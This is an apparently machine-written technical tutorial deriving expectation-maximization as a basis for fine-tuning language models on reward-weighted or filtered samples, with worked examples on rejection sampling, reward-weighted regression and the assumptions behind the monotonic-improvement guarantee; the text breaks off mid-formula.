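# Expectation-maximization for fine-tuning language models on reward-weighted samples

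## Language models, rewards and the expectation-maximization algorithm

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. To apply it to a language model, developers sample many outputs, weight each by how likely it is to count as a success, and fine-tune the model on the weighted samples. In the simplest version, every weight is 1 or 0, so the model is trained only on the right answers. Developers already do this and call it rejection sampling, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, ranks among the most common and least documented methods for training models on preferences. EM also explains why this training should raise the chance of success and under what conditions it does. The explanation relies on some definitions from machine learning and a theorem from 1977.

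### Outputs and their probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The finished sequence is the output, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write as

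$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole output has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over outputs. Raising a setting called the temperature spreads this distribution out and makes sampling more random, while lowering it favours the most likely tokens.

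Supervised fine-tuning starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts paired with good outputs, usually ones that people wrote, and adjusts $\theta$ so that the model gives those outputs high probability. The loss is the negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The three-token output above contributes $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$ to the loss (logarithms here are natural), and if training doubled its probability to 0.2 the contribution would fall to 1.61.

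This loss treats every output in the dataset as equally worth imitating, regardless of who or what produced it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that fine-tuning on a model's own filtered samples can therefore use the same loss as training on human demonstrations. Quality can affect training only through the choice of outputs or a weight on each one.

### Rewards and pass rates

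That judgment usually comes from a reward $r(x,y)$, a number assigned to a finished output by a program or model called a verifier. For mathematics the verifier can compare the final answer with a known one, and for code it can run unit tests. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives both as cases where a binary reward is easy to define, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. These checks cover only what they compare, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning receives the full reward. Where no mechanical check exists, a second model can serve as the verifier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) first trains a reward model on human labels and then fine-tunes the language model against it.

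The standard objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with training on rewards, is the expected reward. For one prompt it is

$$J(\theta; x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

and the full objective averages this over the prompts. When the reward is binary, the sum adds up the probabilities of all the correct outputs, so the expected reward on a prompt equals the pass rate, the probability that one sampled output is correct.

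Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. With independent samples and a pass rate of $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a pass rate of 0.1 on some problem therefore has a pass@10 of about 0.65. Training on filtered samples can work even when a model usually fails, since the model may still produce a correct output within a few attempts. If the pass rate is zero, sampling produces no correct outputs to train on.

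Two models with the same average pass rate across several prompts can have different average pass@10. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 0.1 on each of two problems, and another has 0.2 on the first problem and 0 on the second. Both average 0.1, but their average pass@10 is 0.65 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, because extra attempts don't help the second model on a problem it never solves.

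### A sum too long to compute

The expected reward is a sum over every possible output, and there are far too many outputs to score them all. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ different sequences of length $T$. For example, 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 give $50{,}000^{100}$ sequences, or roughly $10^{470}$. A machine that scored a billion billion outputs every second for the age of the universe would score about $10^{35}$ to $10^{36}$ of them. Solutions to mathematics problems often run to more than 100 tokens, which makes the number of possible outputs even larger. Singh and colleagues call the corresponding sum in their derivation "typically intractable".

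Sampling can estimate the sum with little compute. If 100 sampled outputs include 10 correct ones, the estimated pass rate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03. Training also needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to increase the expected reward. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing a neural network's gradients, applies the chain rule backwards through every operation between the parameters and the final number. It works only if small changes in the parameters produce small changes in that number.

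Drawing a token breaks this chain. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, a correct one with probability 0.30 and an incorrect one with probability 0.70. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the correct output if the number is below 0.30. If it draws 0.5, raising the probability from 0.30 to 0.31 changes neither the output nor the reward, so the derivative along this path is zero. But the expected reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.31, and backpropagation through the sampled output misses this improvement. Most verifiers would block backpropagation anyway, since a unit test has no useful derivative.

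Policy-gradient methods get round the obstacle by differentiating the probability of the output instead of its reward. (A policy, in reinforcement learning, is whatever chooses the actions; here it is the language model.) The basic method, REINFORCE, rests on the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average that samples can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

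Murphy describes each update as sampling from the current model, then shifting the parameters to make each sample more likely in proportion to its reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, often about eight. DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO scores each output by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight outputs are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of outputs with positive scores and lowers that of the others, with a cap on how much any one change can count.

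Standard policy gradient methods need fresh samples each time the model changes. Singh and colleagues say they chose a different method because this takes a lot of compute for very large models. EM lets the developer draw a large batch of samples once and then train on it as an ordinary dataset.

### Expectation-maximization in 1977

*Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) presents a method for finding the model parameters that make observed data most probable when the model also includes hidden variables that nobody recorded. The original problem does not involve rewards. If the hidden variables were known, fitting the model would often be easy. Without them, the probability of the observed data is a sum over all their possible values, and there is seldom a simple formula for the parameters that maximize this sum. Other statisticians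 had already found the same method many times in special cases, and the 1977 paper stated it in general form and named it the EM algorithm.

A small example with two coins shows the procedure. Someone picks coin A or coin B with equal probability, tosses it three times, and records the tosses but not which coin was used. They then pick a coin again and repeat the process. The first session gives three heads, and the second gives one head and two tails. The observed data are the tosses, the hidden variables are the identities of the coins, and the parameters are each coin's probability of heads. The initial guess for these probabilities is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

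The E-step (expectation) infers the hidden variables from the current guess. Three heads in a row have probability 8/27 with coin A and 1/27 with coin B, so the first session used coin A with probability 8/9. The second session's results have probability 2/27 with coin A and 4/27 with coin B, so it used coin A with probability 1/3. The E-step keeps both coins as possibilities, weighted by these probabilities, instead of choosing the more likely one.

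The M-step (maximization) refits the parameters as if the weighted sessions were real data. Coin A gets 8/9 of the first session and 1/3 of the second, or 3 heads in 11/3 tosses, so its new probability of heads is 9/11, about 0.82. Coin B gets 1 head in 7/3 tosses, so its new probability is 3/7, about 0.43. The probability of the recorded tosses rises from 0.0185 under the old guess to 0.0262 under the new one. The statistician then repeats both steps from the new values until the coins' probabilities stop changing.

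In general notation, with $d$ for the observed data and $z$ for the hidden variables, the E-step forms the function

$$Q(\theta' \mid \theta) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid d)\,\log p_{\theta'}(d, z),$$

a log-likelihood of the completed data averaged over the current beliefs about what is missing. The M-step picks the $\theta'$ that makes $Q$ largest. Dempster and colleagues proved that the probability of the observed data never falls from one iteration to the next. Their theorem also covers a weaker procedure, generalized EM, in which the M-step merely avoids lowering $Q$. That matters for neural networks, where training can improve a loss but has no way of finding its exact optimum.

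The guarantee applies to the data as a whole, so the probability of a single session can fall. In the round above, the first session's probability rose from 0.167 to 0.313 while the second's fell from 0.111 to 0.083. The guarantee also does not ensure that the algorithm reaches the best possible parameters. If both coins start at 1/2, the E-step splits every session evenly and the M-step moves both coins to 2/3. They stay there because identical coins always get identical shares. The recorded tosses then have a probability of 0.0219, which is lower than the other starting guess achieved in a single round. Dempster and colleagues expected the limit to be at least a local maximum in almost all applications, but allowed that it could be a saddle point, a flat point that is not a peak.

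To apply expectation-maximization to a language model, we treat the model's output as the hidden variable and success as the observed variable. The E-step weights possible outputs by how well they would explain a success, and the M-step fine-tunes the model on the weighted outputs.

### KL divergence and Jensen's inequality

Both the 1977 theorem and its counterpart for rewards depend on a way of measuring how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$ is

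$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike a distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. For example, if $q$ is (0.5, 0.5) and $p$ is (0.9, 0.1), then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.37. If $q$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite.

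Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a KL divergence. If the training outputs come from a distribution $q$, the expected negative log-likelihood equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$ plus a term that depends only on $q$, so training moves the model towards $q$. KL divergence can also serve as a penalty, with the model as the first argument. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* adds a penalty proportional to the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original one, to keep it from drifting too far as it is trained to increase reward.

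That the divergence can never be negative follows from Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm reads

$$\log \mathbb{E}[X] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\log X]$$

for any positive random quantity $X$. Take $X$ to be 2 or 8 with equal chances. The average is 5, and its logarithm is 1.61. The average of the two logarithms is 1.39. The inequality holds because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on it runs below the curve; the two sides are equal only when $X$ does not vary. Setting $X = p(y)/q(y)$ and averaging over $q$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \leq \log 1 = 0$.

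The proof that EM never lowers the likelihood now takes one line. Moving from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ changes the log-probability of the observed data by

$$\big[Q(\theta'\mid\theta) - Q(\theta\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z\mid d)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(z\mid d)\big).$$

The M-step ensures that the bracketed term is not negative, and Jensen's inequality ensures the same for the divergence. In the coin example, the log-probability rises by 0.345, with 0.256 from the bracketed term and 0.089 from the divergence. For rewards, Jensen's inequality also replaces the logarithm of a sum over outputs that is impossible to compute with an average of logarithms. This average is a lower bound that can be estimated from samples.

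## Deriving the two steps and the assumptions they need

The EM algorithm raises the probability of an observed event, whereas reinforcement learning raises an average reward. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two by showing that an older learning rule, the relative payoff procedure, is related to a form of EM. They used this to prove that, under certain conditions, the rule increases the average reward even when it changes the parameters a lot. A gradient can't guarantee this because it describes only the effect of small changes. For a language model, the connection starts with treating success as an event that has a probability.

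### The success variable

Singh and colleagues introduce a binary variable $O$, which equals 1 when an output counts as a success. Its probability depends on the reward:

$$p(O=1 \mid x, y) \propto f(r(x,y)).$$

The function $f$ is non-negative and never decreases as the reward rises. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", with the same constant for every output. For example, if $f$ returns values between 0 and 10, dividing by 10 turns them into probabilities.

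With $f(r) = r$, the probability of success equals the reward. Under a binary reward, this is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, while under a graded reward, an output that scores 0.2 succeeds with probability 0.2. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) instead uses $e^{R/\alpha}$, where $R$ is a teacher's score for each of an agent's turns and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This probability cannot exceed 1 because $R$ is never above zero. When rewards are graded, the choice of $f$ determines how strongly training favours the best outputs, but the derivation is the same for every choice.

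To keep the formulas short, fix one prompt $x$ and write $s(y)$ for $p(O=1 \mid x,y)$. The probability that the model succeeds on this prompt is then

$$S(\theta) = p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y).$$

This is the pass rate for a binary reward, and the expected reward for graded rewards between 0 and 1 with $f(r) = r$.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs for a prompt. Output A has probability 0.7 and reward 0.2, B has probability 0.2 and reward 0.5, and C has probability 0.1 and reward 1.0. Because the model usually gives its worst answer, the probability of success is $0.14 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.34$.

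### The evidence lower bound

EM works with the logarithm of $S(\theta)$, which for a real model contains the sum over outputs that is too long to compute. The derivation brings in a second distribution over outputs, $q$, which can be chosen freely:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\log S(\theta) &= \log \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y) \\
&= \log \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)}{q(y)} \\
&\geq \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)}{q(y)} \\
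&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log s(y)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line multiplies and divides by $q(y)$, which turns the sum into an average over $q$. The third applies Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside this average. The fourth splits the logarithm in two. The result is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), $L(\theta, q)$. It is high when $q$ favours outputs that are likely to succeed and stays close to the model's own distribution. With a binary reward, the bound is minus infinity if $q$ gives any weight to a wrong output.

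The size of the gap between the bound and $\log S(\theta)$ follows from Bayes' rule. Given that the model has succeeded, the probability that it did so with output $y$ is

$$q^*_\theta(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)}{S(\theta)}.$$

This is the reward-weighted distribution, and $S(\theta)$ is its normalizing constant. Replacing $p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)$ with $q^*_\theta(y)\, S(\theta)$ in the third line of the derivation gives

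$$L(\theta, q) = \log S(\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*_\theta).$$

The gap is therefore a KL divergence, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*_\theta$. In the example, $\log 0.34$ is $-1.079$. If $q$ is the model's own distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the bound is $-1.265$, which is 0.186 lower. This gap equals the KL divergence from $q$ to the reward-weighted distribution $q^*_\theta$, which is (0.41, 0.29, 0.29).

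### The E-step and the M-step

Each round starts from the current parameters $\theta_t$. The E-step holds them fixed and picks the $q$ that makes the bound highest. Since the gap is a divergence, the best choice is

$$q_t(y) = q^*_{\theta_t}(y) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\, s(y).$$

This is the current model's distribution with each output weighted by its chance of counting as a success.

The M-step holds $q_t$ fixed and adjusts the parameters. Only one part of the bound depends on them, so the M-step reduces to

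$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_y q_t(y) \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is supervised fine-tuning on outputs weighted by $q_t$. When the outputs are sampled from the current model, each output's log-probability gets the weight $s(y)$. The constant $S(\theta_t)$ doesn't affect the best parameters for a single prompt, but it varies between prompts, so whether we divide by it affects how much each prompt counts.

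Neal and Hinton showed in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that both steps of EM maximize the same function, the E-step over the distribution of the hidden variables and the M-step over the parameters. They used this to justify incremental variants of the algorithm. In the reward-weighted version, the shared function is $L(\theta, q)$.

### Why success never becomes less likely

Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, proves the guarantee for language models with a short chain of relations:

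$$\log S(\theta_{t+1}) \;\geq\; L(\theta_{t+1}, q_t) \;\geq\; L(\theta_t, q_t) \;=\; \log S(\theta_t).$$

The equality on the right holds because an exact E-step closes the gap. The M-step only needs to satisfy the middle inequality, as in generalized EM. The inequality on the left holds because $L$ is a lower bound at any parameters, including the new ones. Since the logarithm is increasing, $S(\theta_{t+1}) \geq S(\theta_t)$.

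With several prompts, summing their bounds gives the same result for the sum of the log-probabilities of success, but the average pass rate can still fall. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question with the same probability, and the training set has three questions whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. If that probability is 0.9, the average pass rate is 0.70. The E-step puts all the weight on the right answer to each question, and the M-step then lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.75. The sum of the logarithms rises from −2.62 to −2.25, but the average pass rate falls to 0.63. Xu avoids this by averaging the reward over prompts before taking the logarithm, so that the theorem applies to the average.

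### Sampling from the reward-weighted distribution

A language model can produce samples from $p_\theta$ but not directly from $q^*_\theta$. Rejection sampling, a standard method in statistics, obtains the second kind of sample from the first. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, describe the procedure:

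1. Draw an output $y$ from the model.
2. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
3. Accept $y$ if $u \leq q^*_\theta(y) / (M\, p_\theta(y \mid x))$, where $M$ is a constant large enough that the right-hand side never exceeds 1.

The ratio $q^*_\theta(y)/p_\theta(y \mid x)$ equals $s(y)/S(\theta)$, and $s(y)$ is at most 1, so $M = 1/S(\theta)$ is large enough. With this choice, $S(\theta)$ cancels and the third step accepts $y$ with probability $s(y)$, so sampling doesn't require computing the normalizing constant $S(\theta)$.

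Of 1,000 samples in the three-output example, about 700 would be A, 200 B and 100 C. The procedure accepts 20% of the As, half of the Bs and all of the Cs, or about 140, 100 and 100. These counts are in the proportions 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29, as the E-step requires. The acceptance rate, here about 340 out of 1,000, estimates $S(\theta)$. A developer can instead keep every sample and multiply its loss by $s(y)$, which has the same effect on average.

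With a binary reward, $s(y)$ is 1 or 0, so the random number no longer matters. Rejection sampling then keeps the correct outputs and discards the rest, which is the E-step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Yao and colleagues warn that language-model researchers often use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-$n$ sampling, a different procedure that keeps the highest-reward output out of $n$. For graded rewards, the two can differ a lot. In the example, the best of ten samples would be C about 65% of the time, compared with 29% under the reward-weighted distribution. With a binary reward, the difference is small because all correct outputs share the highest reward.

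### Two exact rounds on one prompt

Suppose the model can assign any probabilities it likes to the three outputs. The M-step can then match $q_t$ exactly, and the new model is the reward-weighted distribution itself. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive this update for a more general setting in which an agent takes a series of actions. For a single output it is

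$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\, r(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_t(y')\, r(y')}.$$

| | A (reward 0.2) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 1.0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| After round 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| After round 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| After round 10 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

In the first round, the logarithm of the expected reward rises by 0.432. The M-step raises the bound by 0.212, and the remaining 0.219 is the new gap between the bound and the true value (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The next E-step closes this gap, and the process repeats.

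B's probability first rises and then falls. Each update multiplies an output's probability by the output's reward divided by the current expected reward, so the probability rises only if the output's reward is above the expected reward. B's reward of 0.5 is above the initial expected reward of 0.34 but below the expected reward of 0.52 after one round.

The expected reward increases in each round by the variance of the reward divided by its mean. In the first round the variance is 0.0624 and the mean is 0.34, so the increase is 0.18. Štrupl and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their setting, where improvement is guaranteed as long as the available actions differ in value. Once every output the model produces has the same reward, exact rounds leave the model unchanged.

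Applying the update repeatedly multiplies the starting probability by the reward once per round. After $T$ exact rounds,

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, r(y)^T}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\, r(y')^T}.$$

For $T=2$ the numerators are 0.028, 0.050 and 0.100, which normalize to the row for round 2. C has five times A's reward, so the ratio of C's probability to A's grows fivefold each round, from 1:7 to 5:7 to 25:7.

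Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, users choose one of several images with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and developers train the next generator on the chosen images. If each user sees a very large number of images, $t$ rounds of this give the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $1/t$ for moving away from the original model. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a weaker penalty. In the limit of many rounds, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same relative proportions as in the original model.

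### Binary rewards and the need for more rounds

Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so with a binary reward, $T$ exact rounds give the same distribution as one round for every $T \geq 1$. If A is wrong and B and C are correct, the probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0, 0.67, 0.33), and the pass rate goes from 0.3 to 1. B is still twice as likely as C. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that, of all the distributions that always give a correct output, this one has the smallest KL divergence to the starting model. They value it because it preserves the variety of correct solutions the original model could find.

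Real training on binary rewards takes more than one round, partly because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a model solves problems either by algebra or by trial and error, and must choose algebra with the same probability on two problems. Both methods solve the first problem, but only algebra solves the second. The probability of algebra starts at 0.5. In the E-step, the correct outputs for the first problem are half algebra and half trial and error, and those for the second are all algebra. The M-step averages the two, which raises the probability of algebra to 0.75. In the next round, the correct outputs for the first problem are 75% algebra, so the average rises to 0.875, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Both steps are exact in every round, but the shared parameter keeps the model from reaching its target in a single round.

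Shared parameters can also leave some probability on wrong outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues note that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimizes the divergence from the target to the model, which heavily penalizes missing any correct solution. A model that cannot match the target exactly will therefore tend to spread probability over all the correct solutions and some incorrect outputs as well.

Limited sampling is another reason for more rounds. At a pass rate of 0.01, the chance of getting at least one correct output in 32 samples (pass@32) is 0.28. If training on other problems raises the pass rate to 0.05, pass@32 rises to 0.81. Problems with no correct outputs in one round can therefore enter the training set in the next. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct generated solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics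 questions.

### Five assumptions behind the guarantee

*The reward can be read as a probability.* After $f$ transforms them, rewards must be non-negative and have an upper limit. If two equally likely outputs have rewards of −1 and +1, for example, the normalizing constant is zero and the reward-weighted distribution is undefined. Štrupl and colleagues handle negative rewards by adding a constant, which requires knowing a lower limit on the reward. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the E-step, but adding a constant does. Adding 1 to every reward in the three-output example makes the weights more alike, so the first round raises the expected original reward from 0.34 to only 0.39, instead of 0.52.

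*Every prompt has some chance of success.* If $S(\theta)$ is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The exact update also multiplies existing probabilities, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero, but a correct output that would take a million attempts to find is also missing from the training set. Developers usually drop prompts whose correct outputs are this hard to find. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) leaves out every training example for which none of the sampled outputs is correct, partly to avoid training on tasks far beyond the model's current ability.

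Dropping failures wastes much of the sampling effort on hard tasks. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tried to use failed runs when training agents that fix software. A second model judged each step of a failed run, and training excluded only the erroneous steps from the loss. This raised the share of problems solved by 3.7%, against 2.4% for discarding failed runs. The procedure no longer samples from the reward-weighted distribution, so the theorem does not apply to it.

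*The samples follow the reward-weighted distribution.* If the E-step uses some other distribution $q$, the gap is still open when the M-step starts, and the chain of inequalities gives only

$$\log S(\theta_{t+1}) \geq \log S(\theta_t) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*_{\theta_t}).$$

A divergence of 0.1 would allow the probability of success to fall by up to about 10%. The inequality is almost useless for a small set of samples. If ten different solutions each have a probability of $e^{-50}$ under the reward-weighted distribution, the divergence from an even mixture of them is 47.7. The better argument is that, with enough samples, the average over them is close to the exact M-step objective. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies EM to time series, states that improvement then holds with high probability if the sampling error is smaller than the improvement from an exact round. Xu likewise describes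 the monotonic guarantee as a property of the idealized procedure.

More samples do not help if they come from the wrong distribution. Singh and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7 and consider only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, which makes common solutions even more common in the training data. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is a more extreme case. If each output in the three-output example is a single token, greedy decoding would return A every time, and B and C would never appear in the training data. Yao and colleagues criticize greedy decoding as a departure from EM.

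The theorem assumes that *the M-step does not lower the bound*. Fine-tuning uses only the samples, so a model can fit them better while the bound, which covers all possible outputs, goes down. An M-step that starts from $\theta_t$ and takes small enough steps on the exact objective will not lower the bound. Singh and colleagues instead restart each round from the original model to limit drift. Their new model must then match the previous one before it can improve on it, and the theorem does not ensure that it will.

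Stopping the M-step early is less of a problem. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a simple model with a separate adjustable number for each output. Assuming unlimited samples and a sufficiently small learning rate, they prove that any fixed number of gradient steps per round eventually leads to the best output, even though the M-step never finishes. But neither this proof nor Štrupl and colleagues' proof that exact rounds reach the best possible policy covers models whose outputs share parameters. A language model's outputs do, so it can still stall at a poor solution, as the two identical coins did.

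*The reward measures what the developer wants.* The derivation concerns $O$, which depends only on the reward. Suppose B is a sound solution, C reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, and the verifier accepts both. One exact round raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.33, while the measured pass rate rises to 1. With graded rewards, the effect of a small reward error compounds each round. If a reward model gives a flawed answer 1.0 and a sound one 0.9, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the flawed answer by 1.11, and ten rounds multiply them by 2.9.

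Ferbach and colleagues observed this kind of amplification in image generators retrained on images that a classifier had selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulates users who deliberately corrupt the selection. Adding real images brought the generator's output closer to the real data, but a limited number did not protect it from the corrupted selection. The experiment used small images in ten classes, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how large it would be in language models.

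Even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the prompts used in training. A model that memorized a correct answer to each of them would satisfy every inequality in the proof but might solve no new problems. Singh and colleagues saw a milder form of this on a set of programming problems, where a second round raised performance on the training problems but lowered it on the test problems.

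## Graded rewards: reward-weighted regression and Reinforced Self-Training

Many tasks have no clear line between correct and incorrect outputs. One translation of a sentence can be slightly better than another, and a robot can reach the same point with more or less effort. For graded rewards like these, developers must choose the function $f$ that turns a reward into a probability of success. Robotics researchers worked on this choice long before anyone applied their work to large language models.

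### Positive rewards and robot arms

Dayan and Hinton's method uses rewards as weights, so the rewards have to be positive. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, point out that rescaling is enough to make rewards positive when their limits are known. They wanted a robot arm to move its hand along a set path with as little effort as possible. Their rewards had no lower limit because the penalty for effort grew with the square of the motor commands.

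They gave each command a positive weight proportional to $e^{-c/\alpha}$, where $c$ is the negative of the command's reward and $\alpha$ is a positive number. After each round, they set $\alpha$ to the weighted average of $c$ over the commands. As the commands improve, $\alpha$ falls and the weights favour the best commands more strongly. For example, if $c$ is 1 lower for one command than for another, the first command gets 1.6 times the weight when $\alpha$ is 2 and 7.4 times the weight when $\alpha$ is 0.5. On a small test problem, the adaptive version learned four times as fast as one with a fixed transformation.

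The arm's policy drew each command from a normal distribution centred on a linear function of the arm's state. For such a policy, the M-step is a weighted least-squares regression with an exact solution, hence the name reward-weighted regression. A simulated arm with three degrees of freedom learned commands almost identical to the known optimum in about two hours. An arm with seven degrees of freedom took about six hours and followed its path almost as accurately, although its commands were further from the optimum. For a language model, fine-tuning replaces the regression.

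### Three ways to weight an output

Developers can use the reward itself as the weight, use $e^{r/\alpha}$, or set a threshold $\tau$ and give outputs that score above it a weight of 1 and the others 0. Singh and colleagues describe all three as choices of $f$ in the same derivation. The table shows one exact round of each on the earlier example, where outputs A, B and C have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

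| Weight | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| $r$ | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| $e^{r/\alpha}$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| $e^{r/\alpha}$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.984 | 0.99 |
| Threshold 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the weight is the reward itself, the ratio of two rewards determines how strongly training favours the better output, so C gets 5 times A's weight. With exponential weights, that preference depends on $\alpha$ and the difference between the rewards. C's reward is 0.8 higher than A's, so C gets about 5 times A's weight at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 3,000 times at $\alpha = 0.1$.

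A threshold turns a graded reward into a binary one, so differences in reward among the outputs that pass have no effect. At a threshold of 0.4, B remains twice as likely as C even though C's reward is twice as high. A second exact round at the same threshold would therefore change nothing, and further progress requires a higher one.

### Adding 10 to every reward

Adding 1 to every reward weakened the first round in the earlier example, and adding 10 instead nearly eliminates its effect. The outputs then score 10.2, 10.5 and 11.0, so if the weight is the reward, C gets only 1.08 times the weight of A. One exact round moves the probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.69, 0.20, 0.11) and raises the expected reward on the original scale from 0.34 to only 0.346.

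With exponential weights, the extra 10 has no effect:

$$e^{(r+10)/\alpha} = e^{10/\alpha}\, e^{r/\alpha}.$$

The factor $e^{10/\alpha}$ is the same for every output, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. This is useful for learned reward models, whose zero point is often arbitrary. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trains its reward models in the standard way, on pairs of outputs, with a formula that uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score therefore doesn't change how well a model fits the data.

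Multiplying the rewards has the opposite effect. Doubling every reward makes no difference when the weight is the reward itself, but with exponential weights it is equivalent to halving $\alpha$. A threshold selects the same samples after either change if the developer adjusts it to match.

The damage from adding 10 persists over many rounds. With the original rewards, the expected reward comes within 0.01 of the maximum after 7 exact rounds. With 10 added, this takes 104. Štrupl and colleagues proved that such rounds converge but did not say how many it would take. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give a bound for rewards between 0 and 1. For a single choice of output, the expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after at most about

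$$\frac{1}{\log(r_1/r_2)}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

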